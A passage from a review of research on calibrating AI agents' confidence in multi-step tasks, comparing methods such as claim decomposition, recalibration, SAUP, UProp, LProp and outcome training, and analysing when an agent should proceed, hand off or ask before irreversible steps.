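If the effect is real, an agent may overestimate its chance of success by different amounts at different steps of the same task. An agent fixing the login bug might be far too sure of a solution it found online and only slightly too sure of an edit it has tested. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would then correct the first too little and the second too much.

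The researchers also trained search agents to state more accurate confidence. Their reward gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0, whatever confidence the agent states. A simpler reward gives a right answer 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², where q is the stated confidence. Both answers then earn zero when q is 0, so the agent gains little from being right when it is unsure. Training with the researchers' reward cut ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%, while accuracy stayed competitive. The agents gave a single confidence score for each final answer, so this training reduced overconfidence without teaching them to combine probabilities.

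### Splitting success into claims

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, developed a method that takes the combining out of the model's hands. It estimates whether a finished run succeeded, using only the written record of that run, in four stages:

1. A model splits the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims. Each should be necessary for success, and together they should be sufficient. If the task was to fix a function that leaves out the last number when it calculates an average, the claims might be that this bug is gone and that the fix caused no new ones. The model also restates general claims in terms of the task, such as "the loop processes every item exactly once".
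2. The model looks through the run for evidence about each claim and cites the relevant steps. It labels each piece of evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. If the agent gave up on running the tests, for instance, the claim may remain unverified.
3. In a separate call for each of the smallest claims, a model estimates the chance that it is true. It sees the evidence for that claim and a shortened record of the run.
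4. The software multiplies these estimates.

In one successful run, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance by opening a case, linking a survey and sending a notification, among other steps. The claims about these steps each received a probability between 93% and 96%. The product of these probabilities was 71%, and claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the final estimate to 58%.

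A single estimate that is far too low can make the product far too low. In another successful run, the agent entered a status that the system rejected, and then corrected it. The evidence for one claim included the rejection but not the correction, so the model gave that claim a 10% chance of being true. This lowered the estimate for the whole task to 8%.

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model MiniMax-M3. The tasks were harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, office workflows from EnterpriseOps-Gym, and long tasks from SkillsBench that come with written instructions. Two other models estimated the chance of success, either directly or through the claims.

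| ECE | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, asked directly | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, claims multiplied | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, claims multiplied | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The method also improved calibration for agents in other software. With Qwen3.8-27B as the estimator, ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and from 0.19 to 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Each estimate cost 4 to 7 cents. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that reasoned for longer before answering directly was still much worse calibrated than with this method, even when the longer reasoning cost more. Too little reasoning therefore probably didn't cause its overconfidence.

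### What made the difference?

To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers compared three versions of it on a separate set of 495 runs, using Qwen3.8-27B as the estimator for all three.

| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model splits up the task in its own reasoning, then gives one number | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| The model sees the finished claims and evidence, then gives one number | 0.35 | 0.61 |
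| The model scores each claim and the software multiplies | 0.10 | 0.68 |

Showing the model a list of requirements barely improved its calibration, so forgotten requirements were probably not the main problem. But the list may have been incomplete. Three models checked a sample of Qwen's trees of claims for SWE-bench Verified and judged that between 67% and 82% of the splits covered everything in the original claim.

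In the second version, the model saw only claims and evidence, without any probabilities. It may never have estimated how likely each claim was, so its error may not have been a failure to multiply.

The researchers also separated the effect of scoring from that of multiplying by combining the same claim scores in different ways, on office workflows and on artificial coding tasks from the SWE-smith collection.

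| Rule for combining claim scores | ECE, office | AUROC, office | ECE, coding | AUROC, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Lowest score | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The average of the claim scores was badly overconfident, so scoring the claims one by one isn't enough to make the estimates realistic. Most of the improvement comes from lowering the estimate to account for the many requirements, and the model didn't lower it enough when it gave a single number.

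### Does multiplying only lower the numbers?

These results may simply reflect lower estimates. Multiplying an estimate by a number below 1 always lowers it, and adding another claim can only lower it further. As with the bug-finding prompt for coding agents, lower estimates can improve calibration even if the model is no better at recognising failed runs.

AUROC can help test this because it depends only on the order of the estimates, which stays the same when every estimate is lowered by the same rule. In the comparison of rules, the product separated successes from failures slightly less well than the average or the lowest score did. The main experiment gave mixed results.

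| | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8-27B: average product | 70% | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: average product | 59% | 15% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B: AUROC, direct → claims | 0.66 → 0.57 | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: AUROC, direct → claims | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.54 → 0.65 |

The claims lowered Qwen's estimates but didn't make them better at identifying failed runs. On the Claude Code runs, its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.54. For GPT-5.6 Sol, AUROC rose on all three benchmarks, which lowering the estimates alone could not achieve. Multiplying didn't improve AUROC in the comparison of rules, so the gain more likely came from examining each claim separately.

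Multiplying also doesn't always give the right average. Qwen's average products closely matched the true success rates, but GPT-5.6 Sol's were too low on every benchmark, by 24 points on EnterpriseOps-Gym. Overlapping claims can cause this, because multiplying their probabilities counts the same doubt twice.

Qwen's close match may be partly luck. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the three judging models rated only 42% to 64% of the claims in Qwen's trees as necessary for success, compared with 65% to 80% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Including an unnecessary claim's probability in the product makes the estimate too low, which could have offset inflated scores on the other claims. The benchmarks grade only the whole task, so the results can't show how inflated the claim scores were.

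King and colleagues also tried correcting the direct estimates without splitting up the task. In *temperature scaling*, one number T, fitted on other runs, adjusts every estimate p:

log(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = log(p / (1 − p)) / T

With T = 4, for example, 95% becomes 68% and 99% becomes 76%. Rescaling Qwen's direct estimates this way cut their ECE from 0.49 to 0.16 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and from 0.41 to 0.14 on SkillsBench, close to the 0.13 and 0.11 from multiplying claims. So any method that lowered the estimates enough could have produced most of the improvement on these two benchmarks.

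But temperature scaling didn't help on SWE-bench Verified, where the ECE of the direct estimates rose from 0.18 to 0.19. When the researchers applied it to the products too, the products' ECEs on the three benchmarks were 0.13, 0.07 and 0.06, still lower than those of the corrected direct estimates.

The strongest evidence that multiplying is useful comes from comparing benchmarks. For both estimating models, the products were lowest on EnterpriseOps-Gym and highest on SWE-bench Verified, as were the true success rates. Qwen's direct estimates averaged roughly 90% on all three benchmarks, although the true rates ranged from 39% to 73%. Some of the variation in the products may come from the prompts, which listed three conditions for success on EnterpriseOps-Gym and two on each of the others. More conditions probably lead to more claims, and so to a lower product. But the model asked for a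 direct estimate saw the same conditions and hardly adjusted its estimate, as one would expect if it fails to combine the steps.

Within a single benchmark, the products do little better than always forecasting each agent's true success rate. That forecast would have Brier scores of about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25 on the three benchmarks, and Qwen's products scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24. The products come close to the right average without any record of past results, which is useful for a new type of task, but they would give a developer only a rough idea of which runs had failed.

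The effect on decisions is consistent with this. The researchers scored a user who accepts the agent's work only when the estimate exceeds a threshold, averaging over many thresholds and heavily penalizing confident failures. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, GPT-5.6 Sol's direct estimates scored −2.48 and its products +0.06. A user who rejected everything would score zero, so relying on the products avoided a large loss but was hardly better than not using the agent's work at all.

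### How to tell the causes apart

None of these experiments asked an agent, before it started, for the chance of each step and the chance of the whole plan at several plan lengths. Lin and colleagues asked only about the current action and the final outcome, and King and colleagues judged finished work. The next table shows the results such a test would give if each step's true chance of success were 95%, the steps were independent, and the agent made just one of the mistakes.

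| Steps in the plan | True chance | Inflated steps (99% each) | Failure to combine | Omitted steps (thinks of two in five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 95% | 81% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 95% | 66% |

At five steps, an agent that inflates its step estimates and one that never multiplies give about the same answer. They differ more at twenty steps, where only the agent that multiplies has lowered its estimate. Whole-task estimates alone still wouldn't be enough to locate the error. An agent that gives each of twenty steps a 98% chance would put the whole task at 67%, and an agent with lower step estimates that forgets twelve of the steps would say almost the same. Comparing their step estimates would distinguish the two.

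To test for omitted steps, researchers could give half of the agents a complete list of steps and see whether those agents give lower estimates than the rest. They should ask for the step and whole-plan estimates in separate conversations, since an agent that has just given twenty probabilities may be more likely to multiply them. The question about each step should also say "if all earlier steps succeed", because otherwise the product of the step estimates won't be the right standard for the whole-plan estimate. Researchers could also ask again during the run to see whether the agent lowers its estimate when the plan takes longer than expected. They would need to compare those later estimates with the success rate of the runs still going at that point.

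## Which methods estimate whole-task success better?

Multiplying the scores of individual claims brought average estimates close to the true success rate, but only roughly identified which runs had failed. Other methods use information beyond the text of a single run, such as the outcomes of past runs, repeated attempts at the same task or the model's token probabilities. Collecting this information costs money, so a method that uses it should at least outperform one that needs almost no data.

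### Counting steps

Lin and colleagues built such a baseline, which estimates the chance of success at each step from only the number of steps the agent has taken so far. They fitted it to the outcomes of other runs, then compared it with the agents' own estimates in the household game ALFWorld, where runs could last 50 steps.

| | Qwen3.5-9B: ECE | Qwen3.5-9B: AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC |
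|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| Stated chance, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.549 | below 0.001 | 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Step count | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

Counting steps would have predicted whole-task success better than the agents' stated estimates on both measures. Llama's estimates tended to be higher in runs that failed, so they were worse than chance at identifying failures.

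Counting steps works here because the AUROC in the table compares single steps, and most late steps come from failed runs. Qwen's successful runs averaged only about 18 steps. The product of step confidences probably does well for the same reason, since it shrinks with every step.

But the step count gives the same estimate to every run that has reached the same step. A developer can't use it to see which of two agents at step 10 is more likely to fail, or to distinguish an easy task from a hard one before the first step. A method could therefore perform worse than the step count over whole runs and still be more useful early on.

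The step count is also uninformative when all runs are about equally long. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 2.7 steps on average to answer HotpotQA questions, and the step count had an AUROC of 0.495. Gemini's stated confidence was clearly better than the step count at separating right answers from wrong ones, though far worse calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions, the AUROCs were too close to show which method was better (0.591 for stated confidence and 0.562 for the step count).

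A run's final length would be more informative, but it isn't known until the run ends. Adding it to the baseline raised AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645 for Qwen2.5-32B, so a study that accidentally includes it in estimates made during a run will overstate the method's performance.

### What recalibration can't repair

Lin and colleagues used *isotonic regression* for the recalibrated row of the table. This method replaces each stated estimate with roughly the success rate of past tasks that had similar estimates. It nearly eliminated Qwen's average calibration error. It left AUROC almost unchanged because it can create ties between estimates but never reverses their order.

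Llama's estimates show that a low ECE can be misleading. Isotonic regression couldn't reverse their order, so its best fit gave nearly every step the same estimate of 11%, the share of steps that came from successful runs. The recalibrated estimates were almost perfectly calibrated but contained no information about which runs would fail. Their Brier score was 0.098, the same as a constant estimate of 11% would get.

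Recalibration needs few labels, meaning records of whether past runs succeeded. In the HotpotQA experiment, labels from 25 runs improved calibration in about three quarters of repeated trials, and labels from 200 runs almost always did. More labels did not improve discrimination, which is the ability to tell successes from failures. Improving that requires information that the original estimate didn't contain.

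### One score for the run or one for each step?

Scoring each step separately is one way to get more information from a run. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compares this with giving the whole response a single score. With stepwise scoring, one suspect step is enough to flag the whole response. The agent, a small Llama model, either answered an average of 13.5 consecutive questions about a passage (CoQA) or used a calculator to solve maths problems in about five steps (GSM8K).

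| AUROC | CoQA, whole | CoQA, stepwise | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.502 | 0.624 | 0.556 | 0.546 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as scorer | 0.548 | 0.665 | 0.880 | 0.670 |
| Llama trained to spot errors | 0.689 | 0.952 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

Stepwise scoring was better on CoQA for every scorer tested. On GSM8K the results were mixed, and GPT-4.1-mini did much better when it judged the whole solution.

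A CoQA conversation counts as correct only if every answer is right, so a scorer has to detect a single wrong answer among many. The agent got 81% of the answers right but only 16% of whole conversations. In GSM8K, a flawed step doesn't always make the final answer wrong, and the agent reached the right answer through faulty reasoning in 60 of 879 problems. When Mavi and colleagues judged responses only by the final answer, stepwise scoring did slightly worse and whole-response scoring did better.

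Stepwise scoring therefore suits tasks where every part must be right the first time. If the agent can fix its mistakes, a method that flags any bad step will raise false alarms.

The trained scorer's results may not carry over to other tasks, because it learned from labeled steps of the same kind it later judged. A similar scorer reached an AUROC of 0.940 on private questions about clinical notes, so the approach also works outside public benchmarks. However, a developer would probably need labeled steps for each new type of work.

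### Giving some steps more weight

Flagging a run for its worst step ignores how much that step matters. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, instead combine the uncertainty of all N steps into one score:

U = √((1/N) × the sum over all steps of (WᵢUᵢ)²)

Uᵢ is high if the model gave low probabilities to the words it wrote at step i. The weight Wᵢ is high if the run has drifted from the question, or if the result of an action doesn't fit the action. A small language model measures both distances. In the full version, a statistical model then uses these distances to judge whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track. Zhao and colleagues trained the statistical model on steps that people had labeled.

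Squaring gives large values more influence. If four steps have weighted uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, their ordinary average is 0.4, but the formula gives 0.53.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP with two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o on three question sets. Across the nine combinations, the average AUROC was 0.63 for a standard token-probability score that ignores earlier steps, and 0.67 for the formula with equal weights. Weights based on the distances alone raised it to 0.73, and the full version reached 0.74. Most of the benefit came from the distances, which need no hand labels. The gain varied a lot across combinations, and with GPT-4o on HotpotQA the full version scored 0.778, slightly below the 0.782 from equal weights.

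SAUP's score isn't a probability, so a developer would need past outcomes to convert it into one. It also doesn't compound uncertainty across steps, because the formula divides by N, the number of steps. A twenty-step run therefore gets the same score as a four-step run with the same mix of weighted uncertainties, even though it has five times as many chances to go wrong.

### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

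An agent can be certain about a step only because it guessed at an earlier one. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits:

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + inherited uncertainty

Here yₜ is the agent's decision at step t, and H is *entropy*, which measures how spread out the possible decisions are. Entropy is zero if the agent always makes the same decision and one bit if it chooses evenly between two.

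Suppose the login-bug agent picks one of two files at random, then always makes the obvious edit in that file. Once it has picked a file, it can make only one edit, so the editing step adds no uncertainty of its own. Across all possible runs, though, it could make either of two edits, so the edit has one bit of uncertainty, which comes from the choice of file. A method that measured only the uncertainty added at the editing step would give a value of zero.

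UProp approximates the inherited part of the uncertainty, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps and an exact calculation would take too much computation. At each step the model proposes ten actions, and the software picks one at random and continues from there. The more the ten proposals differ, the more uncertainty UProp passes on to later steps. Duan and colleagues repeat this for ten complete runs, so a twenty-step task takes about 2,000 proposals.

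On Linux command-line tasks with five models, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771. The best simple alternative, which averaged the entropy of the steps over the same samples, reached 0.748. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing inherited uncertainty from UProp lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points. But that reduced version was also worse than the simple average, so inherited uncertainty probably adds less than the drop suggests.

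These are small gains for so much computation. Lin and colleagues also point out that rerunning a task may be impossible if the agent sends messages or deletes files, because the first run changes the situation for the next. And a model that makes the same mistake in every sample will look certain.

### Passing on the alternatives

A single score can warn that an earlier answer is doubtful, but it doesn't record what the other possible answers were. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, therefore pass on a list of candidate answers. Each comes with a weight and a compressed record of the model's internal activity when it considered that answer. New evidence then changes the weights:

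new weightᵢ ∝ ((1 − α) × old weightᵢ + α × evidence weightᵢ) × exp(ρᵢ)

The symbol ∝ means the software rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The number α sets how much the new evidence counts, and ρᵢ is a learned correction for each answer. Suppose three answers start with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the new evidence alone gives 20%, 70% and 10%. With α = 0.5 and no correction, the new weights are 40%, 50% and 10%, so the second answer now has the largest weight. The final uncertainty is 100% minus the weight of the chosen answer.

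Shi and colleagues tested LProp with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four question sets, adapted so that one stage formed an answer from private evidence and passed it to the next stage, which received new public evidence. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, averaging 0.75, and also gave the most accurate answers. With Qwen, passing on only the answer probabilities or a short text summary led to fewer correct final answers on all four sets. The extra internal information that LProp passes on therefore seems to help.

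The two earlier methods did barely better than chance in the same tests, with an average AUROC of 0.53 for SAUP and 0.56 for UProp. On StrategyQA, SAUP scored 0.51 with both models, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 in its original paper. The original results could still be right, because the models were different and Shi and colleagues had to adapt the older methods to a relay designed for their own method. But the drop suggests that a good result in one setup is weak evidence that a method will work in another.

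Other researchers have not yet tested LProp in a similar way. It also needs a short list of possible answers, which exists for a trivia question but not for most bug fixes. Its learned parts work only with the model they were fitted to, so a developer who switches models may have to train them again.

### Learning from past runs

Researchers can also fit the rule for combining steps to the outcomes of past runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which describes a finished run with 48 numbers. Most come from token probabilities, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, and how high it is at the start and end. Others describe the run's size, such as its number of steps. A simple formula turns them into a chance of success:

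C = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of 48 numbers, w·x is their weighted sum, and b is a constant. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights and the constant to fit past outcomes. A reduced version drops the numbers that don't help.

The table shows results for factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE). Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

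| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Token confidence in the last step, recalibrated | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced version | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, recalibrating the last step's token confidence achieved most of the improvement in calibration, but HTC was clearly better at telling successes from failures. On HLE, HTC almost eliminated the calibration error but barely improved discrimination between successes and failures.

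Zhang and colleagues also tested how well HTC carries over to new tasks. A version trained on SimpleQA did as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA itself, but on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, about three times that of a version trained there. The most extreme case was a version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied to HLE. It ranked the runs as well as a version trained on HLE (AUROC 0.645 versus 0.644), but its estimates were typically off by about 50 percentage points (ECE 0.504 versus 0.031).

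Training on a wider mix of tasks helped with this problem. A version trained on seven question sets had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, compared with 0.142 for the best version trained on GAIA. But its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686), and its Brier score of 0.245 was hardly better than the 0.25 from always predicting a 50% chance of success.

### Training the agent on final outcomes

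The methods so far leave the agent unchanged. Hathidara instead trained an agent to give better estimates. Qwen2.5-7B played ALFWorld and stated at every step its chance of completing the game. It tried each game six times, and the training process scored every estimate against the outcome of that attempt:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated chance of success, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, stating 20% gives an average score of 0.84, while stating 90% gives 0.35.

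Hathidara tried four versions of this reward, each with an extra term to stop the agent from always giving the same extreme answer. One such term gives more reward for estimates near 50%, which slightly distorts the incentive. By the formula, an agent with a 20% chance of success would maximize its expected reward by estimating about 29%.

Training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average estimate of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always answering 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054 (lower is better).

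Training taught the agent more than the average success rate, and this showed in its early estimates. With training, AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while the step count scored about 0.5. The untrained agent's first estimate was usually uninformative, and in a test on 64 games it was exactly 50% every time. Among the 10% of early estimates with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66% after training. Over all steps, though, the step count matched or beat every trained version.

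These figures combine two skills: recognizing which games the agent tends to fail, and recognizing which attempts at the same game will fail. Hathidara measured them separately and found that training mainly improved the first. Among attempts at the same game, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after it, with no reliable change. Only 15 to 20 games had both successes and failures, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

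The training method probably explains this. If all six attempts at a game fail, the reward lowers confidence at every step of that game, including the first, and the agent has no successful attempt to learn from. In TextWorld, another text game, the trained agent got better at telling attempts apart over the first three steps, so the limit may depend on the task.

Training did little to help the agent choose which games to attempt. If it had attempted only the half of the games in which it was most confident early on, it would have succeeded in 36% of them before training and 35–36% afterwards. The untrained agent could already rank games by their chance of success fairly well after a few steps, and training mostly let it do so sooner.

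### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Runs per estimate | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | outcomes of past runs | one | none |
| Recalibration | outcomes of past runs | one | stated estimates |
| Multiplied claims | none | one | text of the run |
| Trained stepwise scorer | correctness of each step | one | text of the run |
| SAUP | hand-labeled steps for the full version | one | token probabilities |
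| UProp | none | ten, with ten proposals per step | token probabilities |
| HTC | outcomes of past runs | one | token probabilities |
| LProp | correct answers | one, plus a few sampled answers | internal activity |
| Outcome training | outcomes of thousands of attempts | one | ability to train the model |

Anyone who uses a commercial model without access to its token probabilities or internal activity can't use many of these methods, as the last column shows. For this reason, King and colleagues designed their claims method to use only the text of one finished run. People who run their own models have more options. For example, *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates a coding agent's success from internal activity recorded while the model works.

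A change of model or task probably affects calibration more than discrimination. A stronger model succeeds more often, so estimates fitted to its predecessor will be too low even if they still rank the runs correctly. The HTC results show the same pattern for a change of task. A developer who already checks the agent's work can usually correct the average with outcomes from a few dozen to a few hundred new runs.

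There is much less evidence on whether the better discrimination holds in stronger models. Hathidara's method also helped a 14-billion-parameter model, raising AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73, but the test was small. The tests of LProp used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues and Duan and colleagues included larger models, but those are at least one generation old.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on long runs, because SAUP, LProp and HTC were developed mainly on question answering, where a run usually has only a few steps. Changing how the model is asked for its confidence doesn't seem to make early estimates reliable. *Last Step Matters* tried three ways of asking, including a separate call to the model after each step, and early estimates predicted failure poorly with all three.

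Lin and colleagues didn't test SAUP, UProp or HTC against the step count, and the papers on those methods don't include it in their main comparisons. UProp's AUROC of 0.771 on Linux tasks is almost the same as the step count's 0.755 and 0.768 in ALFWorld. Because the tasks differ, we can't tell from these scores whether ten full runs per task are more informative than the step count.

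## How does plan-level calibration bear on safe autonomous action?

An agent that works alone has to use its estimate of a plan's chance of success to decide whether to start the plan, ask someone or leave the job undone. An error in the estimate does harm when it changes that decision, and the amount of harm depends on how much benefit success would bring and how much damage failure would do.

### When is a plan worth starting?

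Suppose a plan gains B if it succeeds and loses C if it fails, and that doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance of success, starting the plan is worth, on average,

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero only if

p > C / (B + C)

If failure costs as much as success gains, the threshold is 50%. If failure costs four times as much, it is 80%.

Suppose a plan gains B if it succeeds and loses 4B if it fails, so starting it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%. An agent that gives the plan a 90% chance expects to gain 0.9B − 0.1 × 4B = 0.5B. If such plans succeed only half of the time, the average result is 0.5B − 0.5 × 4B = −1.5B. But if the true chance were 90% and the agent stated 99%, it would still be right to start. Overconfidence does harm only when the true chance is below the threshold and the agent's estimate is above it, and an average such as expected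 calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure how often that happens.

Long plans make this more likely. If steps are independent and all must succeed, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has at least an 80% chance of success only on plans of up to four steps. If it believes it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will accept plans of up to 22 steps. A 22-step plan would succeed 32% of the time and lose 2.4B on average.

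The threshold also changes if the agent has a better option than doing nothing. If that option is worth V, the agent should start only if p > (C + V) / (B + C). Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete "the old customer table", and there are two old tables. Deleting the right one gains 1 and deleting the wrong one loses 4. If the agent asks, it will learn which table the developer meant but use developer time worth 0.1, so asking is worth 0.9. The threshold for deleting without asking therefore rises from 80% to 98%. An agent that is 90% sure would gain 0.5 on average by deleting without asking, which is better than doing nothing but worse than asking.

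### Nine paid jobs in a row

Barkan and colleagues tested how models make such choices when failure costs money. They offered each model nine coding jobs in sequence. For each job, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, so the break-even chance of success was 50%. The earlier jobs and their results stayed in the model's context.

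Half of the jobs were ones every tested model could do, and the other half were ones none could do. A model that accepted every job or declined every job would break even on average, while one with perfect judgment would earn an average of 50 cents per job. The researchers ran 512 sequences of nine jobs, covering every possible arrangement of doable and impossible jobs.

The models mostly chose sensibly given their own estimates. Each accepted jobs whose estimated chance of success was above a fairly consistent threshold and declined the rest. They were also risk-averse, accepting only jobs they estimated had a better than even chance of success. They still took too many jobs because their estimates were too high.

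Some models learned from their failures. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth job than on the first, but GPT-4.1's profit stayed near zero. General ability didn't guarantee learning, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved without getting better at telling doable jobs from impossible ones. By the fifth job it accepted only about half of what it was offered, although its average estimate had fallen much less. For example, a model might state a 95% chance of success for every job it can do and 85% for every job it can't. With a threshold of 60% it accepts everything and breaks even, but with a threshold of 90% it accepts only the jobs it can do. A model can therefore compensate for inflated estimates by requiring a higher estimate before it accepts a job. This protects the model's own decisions, but a person who relies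 on its 85% estimate to make their own decision is still misled.

The prompt probably helped by telling models to decline jobs they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The selection also left out borderline jobs, which are presumably the hardest to judge. The researchers used older models with reasoning turned off, as in their simpler coding experiment.

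### Equal risk, different choices

Once a run is under way, the chance of failure is no longer enough to decide what to do. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent can easily recover from opening the wrong file but may not be able to recover from emailing the wrong person. Two runs can be equally likely to fail even though help would save only one of them.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, therefore compare what would happen with and without help. The *intervention advantage* of an action i, such as handing the task to a person, is

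advantage of i = expected value after i − expected value of continuing

Both values depend on everything that has happened in the run so far. In this invented example, success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff subtracts 0.05. Both runs have an 82% chance of failing if the agent continues.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a handoff succeeds | 90% | 10% |
| Value of continuing | −0.64 | −0.64 |
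| Value of a handoff | +0.75 | −0.85 |
| Advantage of a handoff | +1.39 | −0.21 |
| Best choice | hand off | quit |

A rule that hands off whenever the risk exceeds a threshold treats both runs alike. The researchers checked how often this matters by replaying recorded ALFWorld games up to a chosen point and trying every option from there. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing off to an expert was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%.

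Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't change the average loss from wrong choices, because the score still ranked the cases in the same order. Training the same kind of predictor to estimate the value of a handoff, rather than to predict failure, cut that loss by about 80%.

In 300 new games, GPT-5.4 took over from a much smaller model whenever the software called for a handoff. The usual rule, based on the risk of failure, handed off 48% of games and won 37%. A controller trained on the results of handoffs handed off 35% and won 45%. But the controller's average score was only 0.03 higher than quitting every game at once, on a scale where a win is worth 1. The benefit was also small on maths and trivia questions, where the only help available was having the same model check its own answer.

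### When help does harm

An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA questions, these interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

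Let f be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervention raises the success rate only if

f > d / (r + d)

This has the same form as the rule for starting a plan, with rescued runs as the gain and ruined ones as the loss. In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56% for a small Qwen model, so the threshold was 82%. The model failed 89% of the time without help, which is above the threshold, and intervention raised its success rate in the full test by up to 2.8 percentage points. However, only about one trial run in nine succeeded without help, so the estimate of d is based on very few runs.

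A developer can also measure the effect of a check directly by randomizing when it happens. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly decided before each eligible tool call whether a reviewer would check it, then compared task outcomes. In simulated customer service for a shop, reviews improved success for several kinds of order handling. In another set of tool-use tasks, the effect varied with the agent and the skill involved, and some reviews may have made outcomes worse.

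### Before the irreversible step

Lin and colleagues describe choosing when to hand over as an *optimal stopping* problem. Waiting gives the agent more evidence about whether it needs help, but its next step may be irreversible.

Suppose an agent is moving a website's login data to a new database, and its last step deletes the old one. Success gains 1, and failure after the deletion loses 4. Half of such moves are sound and succeed 95% of the time, while the other half have a hidden flaw and succeed 5% of the time. The overall chance of success is 50%, below the 80% needed to break even, so the agent apparently shouldn't start.

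But it can copy and test the data at a cost of 0.1 without risking anything. If the tests reveal which kind of move this is, the agent can delete the old database only when the move is sound. The plan is then worth

0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 4) − 0.1 = 0.275

The agent should start after all, and apply the 80% threshold just before the deletion. The same tests would be just as accurate after the deletion, but they could no longer prevent the loss. The agent therefore most needs to be able to tell good runs from bad ones just before a step it can't undo.

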